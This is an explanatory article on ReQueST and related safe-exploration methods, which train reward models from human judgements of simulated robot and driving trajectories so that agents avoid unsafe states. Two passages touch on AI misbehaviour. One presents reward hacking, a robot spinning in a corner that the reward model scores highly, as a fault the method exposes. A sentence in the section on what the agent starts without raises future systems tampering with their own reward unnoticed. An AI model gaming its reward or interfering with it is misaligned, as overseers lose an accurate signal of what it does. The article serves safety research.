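# Learning reward models from hypothetical trajectories to avoid unsafe states in training

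## The problem and the method in outline

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. The technique has worked best in games and simulators, where mistakes do no harm and the agent can start again. A robot, a car or an assistant with access to someone's email can't start again in this way, and some of its mistakes could injure people or break equipment. One family of methods tries to prevent such mistakes by teaching the agent about danger beforehand, using human judgements of hypothetical behaviour.

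A small robot that collects objects on a raised platform can illustrate the basic terms. The robot's *state* is its situation at a given moment, such as its position and heading, though often the robot observes only a camera image. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as driving forward or turning left. A *trajectory* is a sequence of alternating states and actions, written $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, and a short piece of one is a *segment* or *clip*. The *reward* is the score for each step, positive for reaching an object and negative for going over the edge. The *policy* is the rule that chooses the robot's next action from what it has observed, and training changes the policy to collect as much reward as possible.

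The method also uses two kinds of neural network. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action, such as that driving forward at the edge leads to a fall. A *reward model* predicts how good or bad a person would judge a state or step to be. The distinction matters because a dynamics model can predict a fall accurately without containing any information that falling is bad.

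In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot's early behaviour is close to random, and it cannot learn that the edge is dangerous until it has gone over and received the penalty. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, compare this to a car that has to go off a cliff before the driver can learn to avoid cliffs. In their simulated version of the platform, an arena without walls, a standard agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to stay on. When they made the penalty five or ten times as large, training no longer converged.

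*Safe exploration* is the problem of learning a task without doing harm along the way. An *unsafe state* is one that the user never wants the agent to enter. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) gives the examples of a mobile robot in a ditch and an embarrassing email to one's boss.

### What the agent starts without

The central method in this field is ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) presented in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It is designed for an agent that starts without knowing how the environment responds to its actions or which states are unsafe. The agent also lacks a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which scores a step from state $s$ through action $a$ to the next state $s'$. It can consult a person who recognizes good and bad steps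 on seeing them, but that person's time is limited.

The aim is to learn a model $\hat{R}$ of the person's reward function $R$ that is accurate enough for an agent maximizing $\hat{R}$ to do well under $R$. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the agent may later work in an environment with the same physical rules but different starting states, so $\hat{R}$ has to be accurate even for states the agent had little reason to visit during training.

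DeepMind called this the hardest version of safe exploration. That seems fair, since most other methods, as Rahtz and colleagues point out, need something extra at the start, such as a list of unsafe states, a programmed constraint or a policy already known to be safe. ReQueST needs a person who can tell from a clip that the agent is in an unsafe state or heading for one. This is easy when the agent is a robot near an edge. Rahtz and colleagues are less sure that people could do it for future systems, which might interfere with their own reward in ways no human observer would notice.

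### Why ordinary human feedback comes too late

Researchers had trained reward models on human feedback before 2019. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, in which three processes run side by side. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. The system takes pairs of clips from those trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better. A reward model learns to predict the person's answers, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training of the policy. Nobody has to write a reward function, which helps with tasks like cleaning a table, where a good result is hard to define in code.

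Feedback on clips doesn't keep the robot from going over the edge of the platform, because every clip shows something the robot has already done. As long as the robot has stayed near the middle, no clip shows the edge, so nobody marks it as bad, and the reward model's score for the edge is a guess based on clips of the middle. A person can mark a clip of the robot going over the edge as bad, but only after the robot has fallen. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe such feedback as merely reactive. They argue that to prevent an unacceptable outcome, people must be able to say it is unacceptable before it occurs, which requires a reward model that is accurate about states the agent has never visited.

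Reddy and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a square map where the agent trains from the lower left corner, close to its goal, and a trap lies in the upper right. Agents trained with the method of Christiano and colleagues found the goal and rarely went near the trap, so their reward models learned nothing about it. When the agents started in the upper right corner at test time, they failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed the map to produce this result, so the figure illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often it would occur elsewhere.

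### The procedure in three steps

ReQueST first learns a simulator from recorded trajectories with no rewards attached. The simulator, which many papers call a world model, consists of a dynamics model and a second model that generates plausible starting states. The recordings may come from random driving, from people driving carefully or from records of past failures. They need to cover the platform's behaviour but need not show the task done well. Rahtz and colleagues, for example, told their contractors to explore the arena instead of just collecting the objects in it. Recording took 160 person-hours, against 10 for all the human judgements that followed.

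The simulator produces *hypothetical trajectories*, which the real robot never carries out. In some of them, the simulated robot drives along the edge or over it. A trajectory that the system shows a person for judgement is called a *query*. In the method of Reddy and colleagues, the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. The system then uses the reward model to generate new queries, aiming for those whose labels would be most useful, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.

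The clips also let the person inspect the reward model before an agent uses it. Suppose the system composes a clip to get the highest possible score, and it shows the robot spinning in a corner. This is *reward hacking*, where behavior the person does not want scores highly on the reward model. The person labels the spinning as neutral, the next version of the model learns from the correction, and the real robot never spins. With older methods, people usually discovered such faults by deploying the agent and watching it.

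**Deploy a planner.** The robot does not move until this step. Before each stretch of driving, its software runs many possible action sequences through the dynamics model and scores the predicted states with the reward model. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, and the software plans again from the robot's new position. This is *model predictive control*, an old engineering technique. It suits the purpose because a sequence that goes over the edge gets a bad score in simulation, whereas an algorithm without a dynamics model would have to try it on the real robot. Reddy and colleagues note that other reinforcement learning algorithms would also work in principle. *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, trains robot-control policies entirely inside a learned video simulator to avoid collisions that could damage the hardware.

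### Where real harm can still happen

Judging simulated clips carries no physical risk, but collecting the data to train the simulator can. Reddy and colleagues used random policies to collect theirs, and they acknowledge that a robot exploring this way may enter unsafe states. They argue that one simulator can be reused for any number of later tasks, so the number of accidents stays fixed as tasks are added. This argument is reasonable when an accident only damages a robot, but it fails where even one accident would be unacceptable.

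They also suggest using safe recordings made by people, and Rahtz and colleagues tried this. With their method, every fall during training was a mistake by a contractor at the controls. The researchers then removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new simulator, collected new judgements on its output and fitted new reward models. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one. It helps that people can teach the danger without seeing a fall, since contractors gave negative scores to clips in which the robot only came close to the edge.

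*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter standard for safe exploration, in which every policy that an algorithm executes to collect data must satisfy all the constraints. This includes the trial variants that some algorithms run only so that people can compare them. The paper's own method collects judgements by running policies, so it has to assume a known starting policy that is already safe by some margin. ReQueST executes no policy while it collects judgements, so it meets the standard at that stage. Random driving during the recording would fail the standard, and whether human driving meets it depends on the drivers.

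Deployment carries a risk too, though a more familiar one. The robot is then on a real platform, and it may fall off if either model is inaccurate. The procedure does not guarantee that this won't happen. Rahtz and colleagues report a very small number of errors at this stage.

### Where the idea came from

Siddharth Reddy of the University of California, Berkeley, developed ReQueST during an internship at DeepMind, the AI laboratory, with Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Shane Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind. Legg and Leike also co-authored the 2017 paper on human preferences and the 2022 paper on the test in 3D.

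They also co-authored the 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues to align agents by reward modeling, which means learning what the user wants separately from learning how to achieve it. The proposal lists several obstacles, including outcomes so harmful that the agent has to learn about them without reaching them. It suggests that a generative model of the environment could create hypothetical scenarios for the user to judge, and that an agent with a dynamics model could ask about outcomes that have not yet happened. ReQueST largely implements these suggestions. Leike and colleagues warned, however, that the generated videos might omit important details or make no sense to people, and they thought descriptions in words might be more practical.

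*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also learns a reward model from human feedback on simulated behaviour, and names ReQueST as the closest earlier method.

### Choosing a question and composing one

ReQueST also builds on active learning, in which a learning algorithm selects its own training examples so that people spend less time labeling. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example with 400 points in two overlapping groups. A classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on labels for 30 random points, and 90% when the algorithm chose 30 points that were hard to classify.

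The two main ways for an algorithm to get its questions are choosing from a pool of existing examples and composing examples from scratch, which the literature calls membership query synthesis. Christiano and colleagues use a pool. They train several reward models on different samples of the human answers, then show people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. If no clip in the pool shows the platform's edge, no selection rule can show it to a person. Reddy and colleagues use synthesis. Their algorithm adjusts the states and actions of a hypothetical trajectory until it is as informative as the algorithm can make it, whether or not the robot has ever done anything similar.

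Composing questions can also save labels. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider finding a straight line that separates two classes of points on a plane. To bring the error down to $\epsilon$, an algorithm that chooses from a pool needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon$ in the worst case, while one that composes its questions needs a number proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which grows far more slowly. Choosing is hard when the pool's points lie along a curve and a line can separate any single point from the rest. A label for one point then reveals almost nothing about its neighbours, so the algorithm has to ask about nearly all of them. If it may also ask about points off the curve, it can narrow down the line's position by repeated halving.

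The gain depends on the shape of what the learner is looking for. Wang and Dughmi show that for an interval of unknown position and length on a line, composing queries brings no comparable speed-up, because the interval may be tiny and lie anywhere. A platform's straight edge resembles the separating line, but a small hole in its floor is more like the interval, since a learner that can ask about any spot still doesn't know which one to ask about. These results also concern error-free yes-or-no labels, a much simpler setting than neural networks that score camera images.

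People may also be unable to answer composed questions. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had a network compose images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids with no recognizable symbol. ReQueST uses its simulator partly to guard against this, since the algorithm can penalize trajectories that are unlikely under the simulator. A heavy penalty keeps the trajectories realistic but can rule out the unusual situations that the person most needs to see.

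## Building a simulator from recorded behaviour

The learned simulator has two jobs in ReQueST. It generates the clips that people judge, and it scores each clip for realism, which keeps the search for informative clips from drifting into nonsense. Reddy and colleagues get both from one formula for the likelihood of a trajectory:

$$p_\phi(\tau) \propto p_\phi(s_0)\; p_\phi(s_1\mid s_0, a_0)\; p_\phi(s_2\mid s_1, a_1)\cdots p_\phi(s_T\mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$$

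The symbol $\phi$ stands for the networks' weights. The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and each later factor is the probability of the next state given the current state and action. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. Because the factors multiply, a single impossible step, such as the robot on the platform jumping two metres sideways between frames, brings the likelihood of the whole trajectory close to zero.

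The formula has no factor for the choice of actions, so it doesn't penalise a trajectory for driving straight at the edge, as long as each state follows physically from the one before. ReQueST depends on this because people have to judge behaviour that no sensible driver would choose.

### From images to 32 numbers

Camera images are too large for this formula to be practical. In Car Racing, a video game with a top-down view of a car on a track, each image has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. Reddy and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses the image to 32 numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from them. Because there are only 32 numbers, they have to capture the main features of the scene, such as where the road runs.

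Another network predicts how the 32 numbers change after each action. It is recurrent, meaning it carries information from step to step, here as 256 further numbers. This helps because a still image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. The output is a weighted mixture of five probability distributions over the next state. If the road ahead is out of view and may bend left or right, the mixture can give each bend its own probability. A single prediction would fall somewhere between the two, and the decoder would draw a road that bends neither way.

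To make a clip, the software encodes a starting image, feeds in actions one at a time and decodes each predicted state into a picture. The design follows a world model that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2018. DROPJ, the later method in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, uses nearly the same design for Car Racing, and training the model took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

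Car Racing is the only one of the three original ReQueST experiments that tests a learned dynamics model. For the square map with the trap, Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand, setting the next position to the current position plus the velocity and a little random noise. The agent's success on that map shows what the method can do with a nearly perfect simulator. The handwritten digit experiment involves no dynamics. Its training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, but the researchers trained the autoencoder on all ten digits, so the method could generate images of the missing ones for labelling. A real robot's recordings may not cover the unfamiliar cases in this way.

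### Training on long predictions

Rahtz and colleagues needed a stronger model because their robot has a first-person view of a 3D arena, and the whole picture changes when it turns. Their network has 50 million parameters, more than half of them in the decoder that draws the images. It makes a single prediction instead of a mixture, and training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and recorded pixels.

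The more important change is how far ahead the network has to predict during training. The simplest scheme gives the network real images and measures the error in its prediction of the next one. But when the network generates a clip, it has to continue from its own last prediction, which is always slightly wrong. It was never trained on inputs with such errors, so its next prediction is worse, and after enough steps the images become unrecognisable.

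Rahtz and colleagues instead pick six points in each recording and run the network 150 steps forward from each, supplying only the actions. They then compare ten randomly chosen predictions from each run with the frames the camera recorded. Training therefore penalises a small error at step 5 if it spoils the picture at step 120, which favours predictions that remain usable as inputs. The network also has to retain what is out of view. If the robot turns away from an apple and then turns back, the apple should still be there.

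At the arena's speed, 150 steps last about two and a half seconds. This is longer than both the 50-step clips that people judged and the 100-step plans that the robot later made. The predicted clips stayed recognizable for many steps, and the model reproduced a gate that opens when the robot stands on a switch, although some of the longest predictions became a jumble of colours. Training the model took about two weeks on eight graphics processors for each of six versions of the arena.

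### Where the recordings come from

A dynamics model can learn from any recording that includes the actions, so choosing a source mostly means choosing who or what takes the risks.

A random agent can produce recordings without human effort, but it does nothing to avoid danger. When Rahtz and colleagues ran one for comparison, it fell off the platform in about half of its 100 evaluation episodes. At that rate, 15,000 random recordings would contain roughly 7,500 falls.

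An agent that moves at random also tends to stay near where it started. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) used random movement for a simple maze and an exploration bonus for harder tasks. The bonus comes from random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is high in unfamiliar states, and the agent receives it as a reward, so it learns to seek out states it has rarely encountered. This gives good coverage but is probably the most dangerous source of recorded behaviour on real hardware. In one of the tasks, a robot arm scratches an itch on a person's arm, and the state includes the force applied. A bonus for unfamiliar states could reward the robot for pressing harder than it had before. The experiments took place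 in simulation, so nobody was at risk.

Careful human exploration is labour-intensive. Rahtz and colleagues paid 20 contractors to drive for eight hours each, which produced 15,000 trajectories and about 10 million frames. The researchers told them to visit the edges and the gate, to look at objects from many angles, and sometimes to spin on the spot or ignore the apples. A keyboard key is either pressed or not, so the software randomly varied the strength of each movement to give the simulator examples of gentle steering. The work was dull and the results uneven. Some contractors sat idle or drove in straight lines, so the researchers had to check how often each person's actions changed and how many recordings reached an apple.

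This approach assumes that many people can operate the system safely. Rahtz and colleagues cite helicopter flight as a case where only a few experts could. For aerobatics, ordinary exploration would also not be enough, because the recordings would have to include the manoeuvres.

Using records of past failures causes no new harm, since the accidents have already happened. Neither does recording people doing work they would do anyway, which Rahtz and colleagues also suggest. But records that contain the right data are hard to find. For example, a video of a crash is of limited use for training a dynamics model if nobody logged the steering and braking.

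Where no such records exist, people can stage low-stakes failures. The DROPJ paper proposes letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers, or having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Rahtz and colleagues also suggested using plastic cups, hoping the simulator would generalize. A simulator trained on plastic cups may predict a porcelain cup's fall correctly but not its landing, because porcelain shatters. That may not matter much, since a person who sees a robot release a porcelain cup above a stone floor can mark the clip as bad without seeing the landing.

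### Counting the harm

Whether a method counts as safe during training depends on when one starts counting unsafe events. Rahtz and colleagues start when contractors record their behaviour, and all the falls they count are the contractors'. They admit they did not try very hard to prevent these falls, and they suggest paying contractors to be more careful.

The paper reports zero unsafe states in training for DROPJ, against about 50,000 steps on the grass for a standard reinforcement learning agent, because all of DROPJ's training happens inside the learned simulator. That count leaves out the recordings used to build the simulator, which came from a person playing the actual game, "mostly safely exploring and sometimes taking unsafe actions". The unsafe driving stood in for past failures or controlled tests. There were 600 recordings of 1,000 steps each, so every 1% of the driving spent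 on the grass would add 6,000 unsafe steps, and a little over 8% would match the standard agent's total.

The figure of zero is correct for the stages it covers, but it can't be compared directly with the standard agent's figure, which covers all stages. Leaving out the failures would be reasonable if they were already on record, but they should be counted if someone has to produce them for the simulator.

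The same issue arises with the amount of real-world practice in Liu and colleagues' results. In their simple maze, their method reached a 100% success rate after 30 training runs, whereas PEBBLE, a method that learns from preferences without a dynamics model, needed 200. But building the simulator had taken 1,000 recorded trajectories, while PEBBLE's exploration phase took only 150. The totals are therefore 1,030 for their method and 350 for PEBBLE. Liu and colleagues reply that one simulator can serve many users who want different things from the robot. On these figures, their method needs less real-world practice in total once there are four users, assuming that PEBBLE starts afresh for each one.

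### Warnings about states missing from the recordings

A test by Rahtz and colleagues suggests that a simulator can be useful without recorded accidents. If it needed them, some harm would be unavoidable. The researchers left out the unsafe recordings and redid the judgements and reward models, so nothing learned from the accidents could carry over. The agent's safety at deployment did not change significantly on the platform or in a second arena, where the danger was touching certain red blocks.

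The simulator only needs to show the approach to an edge, so it can be useful without recorded falls, even though it then has no basis for showing what a fall looks like. The contractors were told to explore the edges, so even the safe recordings contain many views from close by. They also gave bad scores for coming close, so the reward model learns that a nearby edge is bad. When the planner simulates a path over the edge, the path collects bad scores on the approach, before it reaches the part that the simulator has no data for, and so it scores worse than a path that turns away in time.

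The explanation also implies that the result should fail for dangers that have no warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They suggest that such a robot might still behave well by keeping to what earned good scores, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. But they point out that this isn't always enough. In the arena with the red blocks, the blocks lay on the way to the apples, so the agent had to learn to avoid them.

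The recordings must also show drivers approaching the edge. The test removed falls but kept near misses, so it doesn't cover drivers so cautious that they never went near the edge. Their recordings would be less useful for building a simulator than those of people who drive close to the edge and stop.

### How much data is enough

To measure the effect of more data, Rahtz and colleagues trained 20 dynamics models on different fractions of a set of 100,000 trajectories, each for about 17 days. One failed to train properly. Among the others, the error on held-out recordings fell smoothly as the data grew from 1,000 trajectories to 100,000, with no threshold below which the models suddenly stopped working. The fall roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about the same percentage. In an appendix, they add that the gains seem to level off at around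 100,000 trajectories. Even training on the full set left some faults in the images, so the researchers suspect that the network's design had become the limit.

The curve is less useful for planning a project than it looks. All 100,000 trajectories came from random actions, which was possible only because the arena is a computer program, and a random trajectory is probably less informative than one from a person told to explore. The curve also measures errors in predicted images, not how much safer or more capable an agent becomes when its simulator improves.

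The DROPJ paper used 600 recordings for Car Racing, stopping there because the error was no longer improving noticeably and the reconstructed images and predictions looked good enough. It also tested simulators trained on only 25 and 10 recordings, repeating the human steps with the same amount of feedback. With 25, the simulator could barely reproduce a bend in the road, yet the car still drove reasonably well and mostly kept off the grass. With 10, the car could manage only trivial driving.

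Twenty-five recordings were nearly enough, which is surprising given that Rahtz and colleagues collected 15,000. The task probably explains the difference. In this game, seen from above, driving safely means staying on grey and avoiding green, and even a poor simulator gets the colours right. When the researchers added potholes and other cars, they collected 800 recordings, and using fewer did more harm than in the simpler game. A project therefore seems to need more data when finer details separate safe states from unsafe ones.

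### Large video models as simulators

The simulators described so far were each trained from scratch on a single environment. Since 2025, researchers have also built robot simulators on models already trained on huge collections of ordinary video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of actions. They then added a predictor and trained it on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. The 23,000 recordings included successes and failures, but training used no information about which were which.

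The resulting model controlled arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. By comparison, Rahtz and colleagues used 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, to build a simulator for one kind of arena. Pretraining on general video seems to make each hour of robot data much more useful, which could reduce the harm done in collecting it. However, the model remained sensitive to the camera's position, which the researchers had to adjust by hand.

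V-JEPA 2 has a drawback for ReQueST because it predicts an abstract numerical summary of the next image, not the image itself. People can't judge these numbers, so ReQueST would need another network to turn them into pictures. V-JEPA 2 works this way by design, because leaving out unpredictable details such as individual leaves makes planning easier. Assran and colleagues compared it with Cosmos, which generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, and Cosmos never completed the task of picking up an object and placing it. A project could generate clips with one model and plan with another, but people would then be inspecting a different simulator from the one the robot uses.

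V-JEPA 2 also had little need for long predictions. Its training included runs of only two steps, or half a second, and in the comparison with Cosmos it planned one movement at a time. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions become less accurate over longer runs, the same problem that Rahtz and colleagues addressed with their 150-step training.

The best evidence on picture quality comes from Google DeepMind, where Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as the robot moved. They used it to test eight versions of a control policy on five tasks, and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The survey *Robotic Video World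 Models* (2026) likewise reports that, across the field, predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies.

The most useful part of this work for teaching a robot about danger is how it creates starting states. An image editor adds a hazard to a photograph of an ordinary scene, and Veo generates what happens next. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the simulated robot touched the hand while following an urgent instruction to grab the block. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. ReQueST's original design would have required someone to record a comparable scene first.

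Choromanski and colleagues used these clips to test finished policies, not to train a reward model, so it is still an inference that the clips would be useful for that purpose. Their adapted model also still needed a large set of robot recordings. The clips last eight seconds and often show contact with small objects incorrectly, and in one clip a new object appears from nowhere beside the gripper. For longer clips, the researchers look to models such as Genie, which learn to simulate the effects of actions from video with no record of the actions. The video used to train Veo had also been filtered to remove unsafe content. This makes sense for a public video generator, but if the filter removed footage of accidents, it removed some of the material most needed to simulate danger.

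## Choosing which imagined behaviour to show

A learned simulator can generate clips without limit, but a person has time to judge only a few hundred. ReQueST therefore scores candidate clips with an *acquisition function* $J(\tau)$, which estimates how useful a label for the trajectory $\tau$ would be.

### Why the ideal score is out of reach

The natural measure of usefulness is the *value of information*, meaning how much better the agent would do, on average, once it had the labels. Suppose the system already has a set of labels $D$ and might ask about a clip $\tau$, to which the person could give various answers $y$. If $V_R(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward function $R$, the clip is worth

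$$\mathrm{VOI}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D,\tau,y}\,V_R(\pi)\Big] \;-\; \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\,V_R(\pi)$$

The last term is the expected reward of the best policy given the current labels. The term before it is the same quantity after the person has answered, averaged over the possible answers. If every answer would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, the two terms are equal and the question has no value. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies agents that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward, gives the example of states that every policy must pass through. An agent should never accept the penalty to learn the reward of such a state, however uncertain that reward is.

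Reddy and colleagues would like to maximize this quantity but consider doing so intractable. A clip of 50 steps with three possible labels per step has $3^{50}$ possible answers, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. Sampling a few answers would give an estimate, but for each one the system would have to retrain the reward model and find the best policy under it. It would have to repeat this every time it altered the clip in search of a better one.

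Even partial versions of the calculation require a lot of computation. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) tested an older method that works out a new policy for each possible answer, but had to leave it out of their larger robot tasks because it took too much computation. ReQueST instead uses four substitutes that are easier to compute and composes separate clips for each.

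### Disagreement between reward models

One substitute relies on an *ensemble*, which is a group of networks trained on the same labels. Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree about situations resembling the labelled ones and to differ elsewhere. In ReQueST, each of $m$ reward networks gives a probability to each label that the person might choose for a step. If $p_i^{(t)}$ stands for network $i$'s probabilities at step $t$, and $\bar p^{(t)}$ for the average over all the networks, the score adds up how far the individual networks are from that average:

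$$J_u(\tau) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_1^{(t)}\,\big\|\,\bar p^{(t)}\big) + \cdots + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_m^{(t)}\,\big\|\,\bar p^{(t)}\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*.

Reddy and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a good step, 0 for a neutral one and −10 for an unsafe one. In a small example of what scores highly under the formula, two networks classify a single step in which the robot rolls towards the edge of its platform, and each assigns to "neutral" any probability it doesn't assign to "unsafe".

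| | Network A: unsafe | Network B: unsafe | Predicted reward | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks differ | 0.9 | 0.1 | −5 | 0.37 nats |
| Networks agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 nats |

The average probability of "unsafe" is 0.5 in both rows, so the predicted reward is −5 in both. In the upper row, each network is 0.37 nats from the average, since $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. At least one is badly wrong about this step, and a label would help show which. In the lower row, both networks match the average, so on this criterion the step isn't worth labelling.

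The entropy of the averaged prediction, another common measure of uncertainty, wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.69 nats in both. The difference matters because some steps are ambiguous. If a person calls a given distance from the edge unsafe half the time, both networks should converge to 0.5, and further labels for that distance will improve their predictions little.

Two networks may also agree on 0.5 because neither has learned anything yet, or agree on a confident but wrong answer. In both cases the disagreement is zero even though a label would be useful. Any small ensemble has this weakness, but the alternatives are hard to use with large networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward function, as the state of the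 art for reward functions with few parameters. Calculating it requires samples from the distribution of plausible parameters, which are hard to obtain for a neural network, so disagreement is usually used instead.

In Car Racing, DeepMind describes the clip with the greatest disagreement as showing the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. It makes sense to ask for a label there, because that is where the correct label changes from good to unsafe.

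### High and low predicted reward

The second substitute is the reward model's own prediction. With the constants above, the predicted reward for a step is $\hat R(s,a,s') = \bar p(\text{good}) - 10\,\bar p(\text{unsafe})$, and the score for the whole clip is

$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau} \hat R(s,a,s')$$

Searching for the highest predicted reward exposes reward hacking, such as the robot spinning in a corner. It can also catch inflated scores that disagreement misses. Suppose the robot happened to be facing a blue wall in every clip labelled good so far. If all the networks in the ensemble learned to reward blue walls, they won't disagree, but the search will still produce a clip of the robot facing one.

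Scoring a safe state too low is less dangerous than scoring an unsafe state too high. If the reward model gives a low score to a harmless corridor, the agent takes a longer route or fails at the task, but it doesn't drive off the platform.

Searching for the *lowest* predicted reward, $J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$, is meant to add examples of danger to the training data, which would be scarce if the system asked only about sensible behaviour. Because the penalty for an unsafe step is ten times the reward for a good one, the search concentrates on clips that the model predicts are unsafe. The person's label then either confirms the danger, giving the model another example of it, or corrects a false alarm.

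The search for low reward works only if the model's predictions already indicate roughly where the danger is. Before anyone has labelled a step as unsafe, the lowest prediction could be almost anywhere, so the search may find a hazard only by luck.

In DeepMind's examples from Car Racing, the clip with the highest predicted reward shows the car driving along the road and around a bend, and the clip with the lowest shows it leaving the road as quickly as possible. Both look reasonable because they come from a fully trained reward model. Earlier in training, the high-reward clip would be more likely to show a fault.

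### Novelty

The last substitute takes no account of reward. It favours clips that are far from everything the person has already labelled:

$$J_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau'\in D} d(\tau,\tau')$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the states in two trajectories. On a map it can be ordinary distance, and for images it can compare the short lists of numbers that the encoder produces. This score can reveal a hazard that none of the networks predicts, such as a trap in a corner that no labelled clip has shown. But it can't distinguish an unexplored trap from an unexplored stretch of empty floor, and many of the questions it selects may therefore be about places that don't matter.

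In Car Racing, when Reddy and colleagues tuned the method for realistic clips, the most novel one showed the car standing still, probably because the labelled clips mostly showed it moving. When they allowed less realistic clips, the car headed for the boundary of the map and the white void beyond it, according to their project page. Nobody had labelled the void, but the reward model doesn't need labels for it if the car keeps to the road.

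### Composing a clip

To find a clip that scores well, ReQueST searches over states and actions together:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

The second term contains the simulator's likelihood for the trajectory, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Every part of the total is a neural network or a simple formula, so the software can calculate how a slight change to any state or action would affect it. The software then repeatedly adjusts all the states and actions in the direction that raises the total, a procedure called gradient ascent.

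Each round of labelling in the full procedure (Algorithm 1 in Reddy and colleagues' paper) starts with this search. The system composes a clip for each of the four acquisition functions, the person labels the clips, and the system retrains every network in the ensemble on all the labels so far.

The simulator stays fixed throughout, but the clips change from round to round because the reward networks change. A clip that exposed a fault in one round should score lower in the next. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* lists this continual cycle as one difference between ReQueST and DROPJ. The cycle lets earlier labels influence which clips are shown next, but it requires someone to be available to label clips whenever a round finishes.

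### Free states and forced states

The search can adjust the states in the clip as well as the actions, an approach called *collocation*. A state doesn't have to follow from the one before it, but an implausible step lowers the likelihood and therefore the clip's score.

The size of the penalty for violating physics depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the simulator predicts the robot's next position along a line with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A clip in which the robot jumps 10 cm away from the predicted point has a log-likelihood lower by $10^2/2 = 50$. If the jump takes the robot from a place where the networks agree to one where they disagree by 0.37 nats, it improves the total only when $50\lambda < 0.37$, or $\lambda$ is below about 0.007. If the robot then spends 20 steps there, the jump gains 7.4 nats and improves the total for any $\lambda$ up to about 0.15. A moderate penalty therefore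 tends to allow a rare violation of physics that leads to a place where the networks disagree, while ruling out constant small violations that don't increase disagreement.

The alternative is *shooting*, in which the software adjusts the actions and the simulator computes the states that follow. The result can't contain jumps that are impossible in the simulator, so Reddy and colleagues write this case as $\lambda = \infty$. However, a small change to an early action alters every state after it. To reach a trap on the far side of a map, the search has to find a whole sequence of actions leading there, and until it comes close, the score may not indicate which changes would help.

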